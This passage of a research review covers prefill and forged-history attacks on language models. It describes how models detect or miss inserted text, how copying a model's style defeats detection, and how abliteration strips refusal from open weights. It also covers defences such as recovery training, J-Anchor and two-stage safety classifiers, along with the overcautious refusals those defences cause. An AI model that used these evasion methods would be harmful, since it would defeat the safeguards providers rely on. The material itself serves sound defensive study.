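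Harmful text would have confused the results, because a model can reject it without noticing that somebody else wrote it. The researchers therefore used 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They put each question to each model in seven different wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

They then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer, as unfinished reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of a reply, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model had continued the conversation, they asked whether it had written all of its previous text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

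Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the reply openings and 9% of the forged earlier turns. It never labelled its own text as someone else's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on a separate set of questions, detected 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the reply openings, with false positive rates of up to 4%. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost nothing.

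The figure for inserted reasoning is partly an artefact of the method. The researchers couldn't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put a visible reasoning block at the start of the reply, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces for a casual question. Its explanations for suspecting this kind of text cited the odd structure 97% of the time. For the other two kinds of insertion, they mostly cited a style unlike its own.

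The 9% figure is the most relevant to newer Claude models, for which the API rejects prefills but not forged earlier turns.

Opus 4.5 was worse at recognising inserted text when the question didn't mention tampering. Either letting it reason first or telling it how such attacks work raised its balanced accuracy on forged earlier turns from near chance to about 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text it detects and the share of genuine text it accepts, so guessing scores 50%.

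Warning Opus 4.5 in the system prompt raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. But when the earlier turn was genuine, the warning also made the model abandon its own answer more often, in 12% of conversations rather than 1%.

### Resisting without noticing

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model resisted the inserted text by moving away from the position that text supported. Detection and resistance often did not occur together. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5, with the first and last columns calculated from the published detection rates.

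| Inserted text | Detected and resisted | Detected but followed | Resisted, not detected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Start of the reply | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Forged earlier turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Opus 4.5 resisted about a third of the forged earlier turns, usually without detecting the forgery. In one conversation, the forged turn stated a preference for a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden, the opposite of the model's usual choice. When asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 treated the forgery as its own earlier opinion but switched to the wildflower garden, explaining, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." In about half of the cases where it resisted, it gave its usual answer without commenting on the forged one.

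When the inserted text was the start of a reply, the reverse mismatch was more common. Opus 4.5 went along with the text and only said it wasn't its own when asked afterwards. A provider that relies on this answer would need to ask the model before showing the reply to the user.

Resistance and detection seem to depend on different cues. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference. For Opus 4.5, the odds of resisting were about 32 times higher when it did. Detection depended more on style, at least in Claude models. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose more than fourfold, but resistance barely changed.

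The gap between resisting inserted text and detecting it was wider for questions about ethics and AI alignment. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the inserted reasoning on these questions, compared with 49% on trivial ones, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When it resisted, almost none of its replies identified the text as inserted. They instead attributed the problem to the question or described the earlier answer as the model's own mistake.

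If the same holds for jailbreaks, a model may refuse a harmful request without recognising that earlier messages were forged. The refusal blocks that attempt, but the provider gets no warning that someone is editing histories.

### How seldom models raise the matter

Four of the study's six authors had published early results in March 2026. Africa, Souly and colleagues reported in *Prefill awareness* that models' ability to recognise text they did not write was shallow, varied between models and datasets, and rarely appeared in normal conversation.

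The June study measured this on 14 models, using conversations from public datasets. In most of these conversations, the researchers had replaced one assistant turn with text from another source. When they asked each model only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of its replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement turn was about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that turn as certainly inserted when asked, but ignored it when continuing the conversation.

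Of the models asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time. GPT-4o would do so 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The tested models generally hadn't written the original turns either, so this experiment measures whether a model notices that a turn doesn't fit the conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing.

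### Mistaken ownership

The absence of false positives for Opus 4.5 doesn't generalise to every setting. Wang and colleagues also showed models records of coding tasks and asked who had done the work. Opus 4.6 nearly always denied having done it, even for most of its own successful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, claiming a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and adding, "I remember the whole thinking process."

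Some models were more willing to claim successful work as their own than failed work, whoever had done it. Others picked up accidental clues. The researchers' software had attached hidden tags to some messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. On ordinary chats, leaving the tags in changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points. A provider's software could cause similar false alarms if it reformats old messages.

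### Self-reports after harmful replies

Tests using trivial preferences measure recognition cleanly but bear little resemblance to jailbreaks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. For each request, they let the model reply normally and also forced it to start with a compliant prefill, in many cases one optimised for that request and model. They then asked the model Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident.

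When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. They also disown many replies that nobody tampered with, so this figure doesn't show that they can detect the other three-quarters of the attacks. The table shows the results for five of the models across all the requests.

| Model | Genuine replies disowned | Prefilled replies disowned |
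|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 65% |

Qwen3-14B is the best at telling its own replies from ones it did not write, but it would still wrongly flag about one genuine reply in six. The answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B give almost no information about whether the model wrote the reply. Larger models aren't reliably better, since Qwen3-32B does far worse than Qwen3-14B.

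The answers also depend on the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three largest Qwen models answered no almost every time, whether or not the response contained a prefill. Qwen3-14B could therefore answer that it hadn't meant a reply and also that nobody had tampered with that reply.

Nguyen and colleagues found that much of the apparent recognition comes from the same mechanism as refusal. In six of the models, they removed the pattern of internal activity most closely associated with refusing. The rates at which those models claimed genuine and prefilled replies as their own were then within six percentage points of each other. Removing a random pattern also reduced the difference in some models, so refusal isn't the whole explanation.

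When the prefills were harmless, the Qwen models stopped distinguishing them from genuine replies, which also suggests they had been reacting to harmful content rather than recognising that they had not written the text. The two larger Gemma models still reacted to harmless prefills, so they must have used some other cue.

This makes the self-report partly a second chance to refuse, after the harmful text has appeared. It can still be useful, because a model may object to a finished answer that it failed to stop while writing, but an attack that suppresses refusal may also suppress this later objection.

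The researchers trained nine models to report genuine replies as their own and prefilled ones as not their own. All the models with at least 8 billion parameters became more accurate in their self-reports, but most of the nine also became more likely to comply with a harmful prefill. The largest increase in attack success rate was 28.6 percentage points, on Gemma-3-27B. The improvement in accuracy didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The paper recommends screening outputs with a separate safeguard instead of relying on self-reports.

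### Imitating the model's style

An attacker can exploit models' reliance on style. In the main preference test, each model had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for the other option. When Wang and colleagues added five of the model's ordinary answers as examples to imitate, Opus 4.5 detected the inserted text far less often.

| Inserted text | Detected without examples | Detected with five examples |
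|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 0% |
| Forged earlier turn | 9% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89% to 4% on inserted reasoning and from 66% to 3% on reply openings. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, but by less. Anyone who can chat with a model can collect five ordinary answers, so this countermeasure takes an attacker almost no effort.

Attackers may find it harder to imitate the target model's style in a jailbreak, because the target will usually refuse to write the harmful reply and they would have to write it by hand or use another model. In the experiment with 14 models, several rated text as slightly more suspicious when one model had tried to copy another's style, so a poor imitation can itself raise suspicion. But the experiment didn't test harmful text that a different model had written from genuine examples.

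Crude forgeries are easier to detect, though not for every model. Opus 4.5 detected 93% of inserted text that had been rewritten in pirate dialect, and Sonnet 4.5 detected nearly all of it. DeepSeek V3 detected none in 2,076 attempts.

### What such a signal is worth

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a forged earlier turn. Asking Opus 4.5, which has a 9% detection rate, would catch 90 of them and miss 910. The number of false alarms is uncertain, even though the test found none. If the researchers checked each of the 652 questions once, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 0.5%, which would mean up to about 4,600 false alarms in the million conversations.

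A model correctly recognising that it did not write a message doesn't prove an attack, because the message could be a site owner's greeting or a developer's example answer. If the user has only deleted a refusal, there is no added text for the model to recognise as someone else's. Where the provider can require an authentication code, the code detects changed text far more reliably, so self-recognition is mainly of interest for histories that arrive without one.

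Asking a model whether it wrote a message adds most to other checks when it catches attacks they miss. If a content filter caught 60% of attacks and the model's answer independently caught 9%, together they would catch about 64%. The gain could be smaller if the model mostly disowns harmful text, which the filter already looks for. Style is more likely to provide separate information, but attackers can imitate it.

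A provider could instead measure how improbable each assistant turn is under the model. The model already computes much of what this requires when it reads the history. This would avoid the problem of how to word the question and would not rely on the model to flag edited turns unprompted, but none of these studies tested it as a defence. Turns that people wrote for ordinary reasons would probably score high too, and an attacker could lower the score by choosing more probable words.

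## Making models refuse even after a forged turn

A model can resist a forged turn without recognising it as forged, as Claude Opus 4.5 often did in the preference tests. Developers can try to strengthen this resistance by training the model or adjusting its internal activity while it runs. These defences matter most for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can skip any check on the history and any filter around the model.

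### Recovery training

The idea goes back to 2024, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that safety training should reach "more than just a few tokens deep". Refusal was concentrated near the start of a reply, the part that a prefill replaces. They therefore trained the model on replies that start to comply and then refuse. To take a harmless example, a model that shouldn't spoil a film would learn to follow "The murderer is" with "actually, I won't give that away."

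For each harmful request, the training minimises

loss = −log P(refusal | request, compliant opening)

so the model learns to make a refusal likely even after an opening that promises an answer.

By 2026, recovery training had become part of larger defences. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included it in a method designed mainly to stop people from editing refusal out of a model's weights. They drew a new compliant opening for each request at every training step. They also added the same recovery examples to ReFAT, an older method that trains a model to refuse even after its refusal signal has been removed. The table shows how far Qwen2.5-7B complied with forbidden requests after a prefill, scored by a classifier from 0 to 1.

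| Training | Without recovery examples | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Not applicable |
| ReFAT | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| INSEP | 0.06 | 0.02 |

ReFAT alone made the model much more vulnerable to prefills, and adding the recovery examples reversed only part of that increase. When added to INSEP, the recovery examples removed about two-thirds of the remaining harm. The model refused 6.7% of harmless requests with the recovery examples and 5.9% without them, compared with 5.1% before any training. The test prefills were agreeable openings similar to those in training, so the results don't show how the model would handle an opening tailored to the defence.

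The training also has to include ordinary answers to harmless requests. When Brugere and colleagues left these out, the prefill score fell to an apparently better 0.01, but the model refused 29% of harmless requests and only 59% of its responses were coherent.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the clean one. The clean response comes from the original model, so nobody has to write the right answer. In June 2026, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied four variants to prefills. Each variant compares something different between the clean and altered versions:

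- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) compares the model's predictions for the next token.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the internal state that passes from layer to layer.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how much attention the model gives to each earlier token.
- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares activity inside the processing blocks that follow attention in each layer.

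Only the first suits prefills. The other three compare the model's activity over the request, which a prefill can't change, so there is no difference to train on.

BCT first records which tokens the original model would favour at the start of its reply, typically the beginning of a refusal. It then pushes the trained model to predict those same tokens at every position in the prefill, so the model learns to break off and refuse wherever the prefill stops. The researchers also trained on some ordinary refusals, to keep the model from making its predictions on clean and altered conversations consistent by favouring compliance in both.

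They measured the result with the prefill attack rate:

prefill attack rate = P(model complies | request and prefill) − P(model complies | request alone)

The test used 50 pairs of harmful requests and prefills from a different dataset from the training material.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| ACT | 50% | 80% |
| AttCT | 46% | 36% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |
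| MLPCT combined with BCT | 0% | 0% |

The combined method probably works because of BCT, since MLPCT alone made the model less coherent. ACT more than doubled the attack rate on Gemma.

The prefill attack rate isolates the effect of a prefill by subtracting the harmful answers that the model would have given anyway. But a model that complied with every request, with or without a prefill, would also score zero. The paper gives only the difference between the two compliance rates, not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether a zero means the model is safe. The sample is also small: even if none of the 50 prefilled requests succeeded, the true success rate could be nearly 6%.

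The researchers didn't adapt the prefills to the trained models or report how often the prefill-trained models refused harmless requests. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly after BCT, from 59.4% to 58.6%, but a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse too many harmless requests.

Training against other attacks helped somewhat. On another set of requests, BCT using only disguised harmful requests cut the success rate of prefill attacks on Gemma from 52% to 34%. After BCT to keep Gemma calm when users repeatedly reject its answers, its result on plainly harmful requests rose from 0.49 to 0.87. This change is hard to interpret because it is reported as a rise in attack success in the main text but as a rise in refusals in an appendix.

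### Restoring refusal while the model runs

J-Anchor, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, works without changing the model's weights. It builds on their finding that the model's internal refusal signal fades during a prefill, while the harm signal remains detectable. The defence records both signals before the prefill can affect them, then restores the refusal signal that the prefill removes.

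It first reads the signals at the token that labels the coming reply as the assistant's. Each is scored in standard deviations above its average for harmless requests. If the larger of the two, averaged over three selected layers, is no higher than 0.75, J-Anchor leaves the request alone. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(refusal score, harm score)

The strength ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the refusal score is 2, the harm score is 3 and ρ is 3, the target is 9. If the refusal signal then drops to 1 during the prefill, J-Anchor raises it by 8. Once the model starts writing freely, J-Anchor still monitors the signal but raises it only if it falls below its original score, which is 2 in this example.

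The next table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests designed to identify overcautious models.

| Model | Short prefill, undefended | Short prefill, J-Anchor | 500-token prefill, undefended | 500-token prefill, J-Anchor | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54–65% | 0–3.8% | 88–90% | 0–2.5% | 7.6%, 7.6% |
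| Gemma-4-E4B | 81–89% | 0–0.6% | 91–94% | 0% | 12.0%, 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64–79% | 0–0.3% | 83–92% | 0–1.0% | 6.0%, 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68–82% | 0–5.0% | 82–91% | 1.0–11.5% | 4.0%, 5.6% |

These are large reductions for a fairly small increase in refusals of harmless requests, though the measured increase depends on the judge. On a second set of harmless requests, Gemma's refusal rate rose from 22.7% to 26.7% according to one automated judge and from 3.0% to 11.7% according to another.

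The choice of judge also affects the comparison with Any-Depth Alignment, a defence that re-inserts the marker for an assistant turn partway through the reply, prompting the model to reassess the request. One version uses a trained classifier to read that reassessment. On Gemma, this version refused 60% of the XSTest requests according to the first judge, while J-Anchor refused 16%. According to the second judge, this version refused 13% and J-Anchor 16%. J-Anchor was still better at stopping prefills on that model, but it no longer had an advantage on harmless requests.

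Leaving low-scoring requests alone helps preserve performance on ordinary tasks. When the researchers removed that condition on Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%. Removing the harm score from the target raised the success rate of long prefills from 0–1% to 9–24%.

One attack did adapt to J-Anchor, unlike the prefills. In a test on Qwen3.5-4B, another model ran Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack, and adapted its messages to the defended model's replies. J-Anchor cut the success rate from 28% to 7% without a prefill and from 89% to 14% when the attacker added a 500-token one. With the prefill, J-Anchor switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those produced a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of them produced harmful answers, so the weak point was deciding when to intervene.

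### Drafting an answer and checking it

A disguised request may look harmless until the model starts to answer it. In a method first released in 2025, Cao, Xu and colleagues (*Reasoned Safety Alignment*, 2026) therefore have the model summarise its intended answer in one to five sentences, check the summary against a safety policy, and then write either a full answer or a refusal. The service hides the summary and the check from the user.

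The researchers built about 80,000 training examples, including harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse anything with an odd format. A second version added reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe summaries, safe final answers and helpful replies to harmless requests. They tested both versions on 313 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with seven kinds of jailbreak. One of these, PAIR, uses another model to keep rewriting the request based on the target's replies, so it adapts to the defence.

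| Model and training | Average attack success | PAIR success | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 50% | 74% | 6.7% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on examples | 10% | 30% | 5.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1% | 3% | 3.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69% | 89% | 7.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on examples | 10% | 28% | 5.5% | 75.5% |
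| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 2% | 4% | 4.0% | 76.1% |

The models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, but lost two to four points of accuracy in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The classifier that judged these attacks also supplied the safety reward in reinforcement learning, so it could have overstated the safety of the version trained that way. A separate classifier still measured a drop in average attack success on Llama, from 35% to 4% with the examples and 0.4% with reinforcement learning. The training data included PAIR attacks but not TAP, an adaptive attack whose success on Llama still fell from 58% to 15% with the examples and 0.3% with reinforcement learning.

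Much of the benefit may come from reasoning about the policy, whether or not the model drafts an answer first. Cao and colleagues also trained a model on the same requests using their own version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model checks the request without drafting an answer. Against ready-made PAIR prompts, the original Llama model failed 65% of the time, compared with 15% for the model that only checked the request and 10% for the model that drafted an answer first.

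The extra text increased the time Qwen2.5-7B needed to finish a mathematics test set from 58 seconds to 77. A variant that learned to skip the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds. The trained models were faster on harmful requests because they gave short refusals instead of long answers.

There is much less evidence on prefills. The researchers took four kinds of harmful prompt and added text that imitated the model's own planning format. On the version of Llama trained on examples, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 7%, and the rate for the ready-made PAIR prompts rose from 10% to 22%. They didn't optimise the text beyond matching the format, and they reported no corresponding result for the undefended model.

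The paper also describes appending the text to the jailbreak prompts and suggests rejecting user messages that contain the format's special tags. The test may therefore have put the text in the user's message, not at the start of the reply. Prefilling the reply would be a harder test, because the attacker could write part of the safety check as well as part of the answer.

### Whether the protection extends to forged earlier turns

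None of these four studies reports how often a forged assistant turn earlier in the history still leads to a harmful answer. Their tests cover forced openings, disguised requests and, for J-Anchor, genuine multi-turn conversations. This gap matters for commercial services because newer Claude models already reject prefills but accept forged histories.

Recovery training and BCT teach the model to abandon a reply it has already begun. After a forged earlier turn, the model starts a new reply, so there is no bad opening to abandon. It can still refuse from the first token, but the forged history may make refusal less likely. Training only on bad openings does not specifically teach the model to discount that history.

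Consistency training could address this directly by pairing each request with a clean history and a forged one. All four variants could be applied, because the forged text comes before the user's latest message and affects how the model processes it. The closest evidence is another experiment by Gautam and colleagues, which placed 32 harmless facts about a notorious person before a question. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted the person's identity in 93% of its answers. BCT and MLPCT each cut this to 0%, ACT to 39% and AttCT to 49%, but MLPCT also made answers worse when the facts described admirable people. Adopting an identity is quite different from continuing a forged concession, but the experiment shows that training can reduce the influence of earlier text.

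J-Anchor takes its reference reading just before the reply, after the model has processed any forged turns. If those turns weaken the harm and refusal signals, J-Anchor may set its target too low or never switch on, as happened in some of the Crescendo conversations.

Answer-then-check seems better suited to histories where only a forged assistant turn mentions the dangerous subject. The user's latest message might be just "go on", but the model would have to name the subject in its draft answer. The forged history could still influence how the model judges that draft, so this advantage needs testing. A fair test would compare responses to the same harmful requests after clean and forged histories, before and after training, and repeat the comparison with harmless edits.

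### How much authority an assistant turn should have

Developers could also train models to limit the authority of assistant turns, much as the instruction hierarchy ranks user messages below system messages. The natural rule is that a model's apparent earlier agreement shouldn't get a user anything they couldn't get by asking. In the altered knock-knock joke, the model can acknowledge the line about only doing riddles without treating it as a rule. But models can't disregard all their earlier turns. A user who replies "the second one" is referring to a list the model wrote, and a coding agent needs to remember the plan it proposed.

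Training of this kind might have helped Claude Sonnet 4. When Kaya and colleagues tried to make it misuse a notification tool, it obeyed forged assistant turns but not user messages.

A ranking of roles is less obviously useful when the forged turn contains no instruction. If the turn only makes the model appear to have started helping, the model may continue without any conflict between roles. Developers would need training examples in which the assistant has already agreed to something improper and the right response is to stop.

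Telling a model what to prioritise can make it overcautious. Cao and colleagues tested a prompt that ranked goals instead of roles, placing safety above helpfulness. On DeepSeek-V3, it cut the success rate of ready-made PAIR attacks from 82% to 16%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 19%. On GPT-4.1, attack success fell from 69% to 28% and refusals rose from 6% to 9%.

### When the attacker holds the weights

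Some defences inside the model are easier than others to remove once someone has downloaded it. J-Anchor is extra software that runs alongside the model, so anyone running their own copy can leave it out. Recovery training, consistency training and answer-then-check change the model's weights. These changes come with every copy, but anyone who has the weights can change them again.

One common way to do this is abliteration, which removes refusal without retraining. It finds the direction r in which the model's average activity on harmful requests differs from its average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. It then edits each weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state:

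new W = (I − r rᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix, which alone would leave W unchanged, and the subtraction removes whatever W would have written along r. The edited model can no longer produce its refusal signal in that direction.

INSEP makes that direction harder to find. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests produce similar activity along r, while keeping its refusals and ordinary answers. Across eight models, basic abliteration gave an average harm score of 0.46 on the originals and 0.08 on the protected versions. With Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for the most effective edit, the scores were 0.82 and 0.08. INSEP also cut the average prefill score from 0.34 to 0.04. The protected models refused some harmless requests, and the rate was highest on Phi-4, at 22%.

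Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose where and how strongly to edit the protected model, but not optimise against it to find a new direction. They also excluded attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples.

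## Costly second checks for suspicious edits

Instead of refusing every edited conversation, a provider can use escalation, in which a quick check examines every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Most edits are innocent, so refusing them all would mainly punish honest users. Escalation suits edited histories because software can detect a change with very little computation, whereas working out its purpose usually takes another language model.

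### Signals of an anomalous edit

An edit is anomalous if it gives the provider a reason to examine the conversation more closely. The table lists four signals the provider can use, all of which also have innocent causes.

| Signal | How a provider could detect it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A failed integrity check | The authentication code doesn't match the text | A corrected typo, or software that reformats old messages |
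| An assistant turn the provider never produced | The turn has no valid code and matches no stored reply | A greeting, an example answer or another company's model |
| A deleted refusal | The provider remembers refusing, but the refusal is missing | A user rewording a question that the model misunderstood |
| A sudden change of topic or style | A statistical comparison with other turns | A user changing the subject |

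A deleted refusal is the hardest of these edits to prove, because even chained codes miss a refusal cut from the end of the history. To detect it, the provider has to keep its own record, which needn't contain the text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar record. When a safety classifier declines a request and a second model answers instead, the API can store a hash of the conversation so far and the second model's name for about an hour. Anthropic uses the hash to send later turns directly to that model.

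In the same way, a provider could store a hash of the history that preceded each refusal, and escalate to the second check if the same history soon came back with a different final request. An attacker could evade this by changing one word of the history, but if the provider also issues authentication codes, the edited history would fail authentication.

Anthropic also compares resent histories for billing. Under the rules in *Fallback credit*, a developer who retries a refused request on another model avoids an extra charge if the system prompt, messages and tools match the refused request exactly. The developer may add only one assistant message repeating what the first model had already written. If the match fails, the developer loses the credit but can still send the request. A mismatch can be accidental, because two requests with identical text can fail to match if one has an extra technical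 header. The resulting error looks the same as one caused by changed text.

Detecting a change of topic or style doesn't require a key or a record. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) measures how unusual a turn is by converting it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging its distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones. Adding this measure to existing jailbreak classifiers generally reduced the share of harmless conversations that the system stopped. But the measure compares a turn with harmless text in general, not with the rest of its conversation, so it would probably miss "Sorry, I only do riddles." in the knock-knock joke, which is an ordinary sentence.

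### Evidence of an edit and evidence of harm

A failed integrity check shows that the history changed, but not whether the change helps anyone do harm. That depends on the subject of the conversation and on the reply the model is about to give. A conversation can also be harmful without any edit.

An invented example shows why the provider needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose 50,000 of a million conversations contain edits, and 50 of the edited ones are abusive. The provider's harm check detects 95% of abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

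| Policy | Abusive edited conversations caught | Legitimate conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every edited conversation | 50 | 49,950 |
| Check only edited conversations for harm | About 48 | About 500 |
| Check all conversations for harm | About 48 | About 10,000 |

Checking only edited conversations catches nearly all abusive edits and raises 95% fewer false alarms than running the same check on all traffic, but it misses all abuse that involves no edit. Even then, only about 9% of flagged conversations are abusive, because abuse is so rare.

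Suppose the 950,000 unedited conversations include another 50 abusive ones. An edited conversation is then 19 times as likely to be abusive as an unedited one, yet 99.9% of edited conversations are still innocent. In this example, an edit is a good reason to look more closely, but it is too weak a sign of abuse to justify refusing.

### The cost of checking twice

If every request goes through a cheap check and some go on to an expensive one, the expected cost per request is

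cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of requests that the provider escalates. If the cheap check costs 0.01 cents, the expensive one costs 1 cent, and the provider escalates 5% of requests, the average cost per request is 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 cents. Running the expensive check on every request would cost 1 cent each.

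Escalating only some conversations saves money but can miss abuse, because the second check never examines what the first one lets through. If the first check escalates 90% of abusive conversations and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. The provider can lower the first check's threshold to miss fewer, but this raises f and therefore the cost.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

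The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules for which content to allow or block.

The previous version had one classifier for the user's input and another that checked the model's output in isolation. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in coded terms, such as calling chemicals "food flavourings". An output classifier given only the coded answer may not flag it.

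Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. This should also help with forged histories, where the dangerous subject may appear only in an invented assistant turn.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the previous system, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. The smaller classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

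The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger one's compute is set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the share reported in the paper. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, so escalation itself contributed a factor of less than two. To save much more, the researchers had to reduce the compute used by the first stage.

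They did this with a probe like Kwon's, which reuses internal activity that the model has already computed. At each token, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the model's activity across all its layers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One odd token can produce a high score, so the system uses a running average. The training method also concentrates on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Without that, a conversation that turned harmful at the end would teach the probe to distrust its harmless beginning.

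Probes need very little computation. On one 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Earlier research by Anthropic found that a first stage requiring little computation could cut computing costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but it hadn't tested the classifiers against attackers who targeted them directly.

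In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold. A larger classifier then examines them, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage still uses the probe alongside the classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of past jailbreak attempts, the combination worked better than either alone.

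| System | Computing needed, relative to the previous system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Anthropic measured its refusal rate on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what it received. The 0.05% includes any requests that deserved refusal, so at most 0.05% of traffic would have been wrongly refused.

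### How far the red-team results go

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such strategies in 695,000 attempts on the previous system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. No strategy they found against the final system worked on all eight questions.

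These counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, the final system would still do this well about 15% of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models in the tests, and Anthropic changed the questions and the reward scheme along the way. The evidence for lower costs is therefore much stronger than the evidence for better protection, although the final system shows no sign of being weaker.

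Test results also depend on the testers' skill. Nobody in the reward programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for forged turns.

Anthropic still uses the design. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a probe reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 5 on every request and passes anything it flags to a second stage. OpenAI also has a two-stage system, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak.

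Newer models refuse more often than one might expect from the 0.05% figure. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%. AWS warns customers in *Claude Fable 5.1* that this model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models. These safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same things.

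### Using an edit as the trigger

Constitutional Classifiers++ escalates an exchange when its content looks suspicious, whether or not anyone has edited the history. Using an edit to trigger a second check is still a proposal. Anthropic's prefix check is the closest deployed example, since a change before a thinking block can cause an error or make the model lose its earlier reasoning. But Anthropic doesn't describe a second check for whether the changed conversation is harmful.

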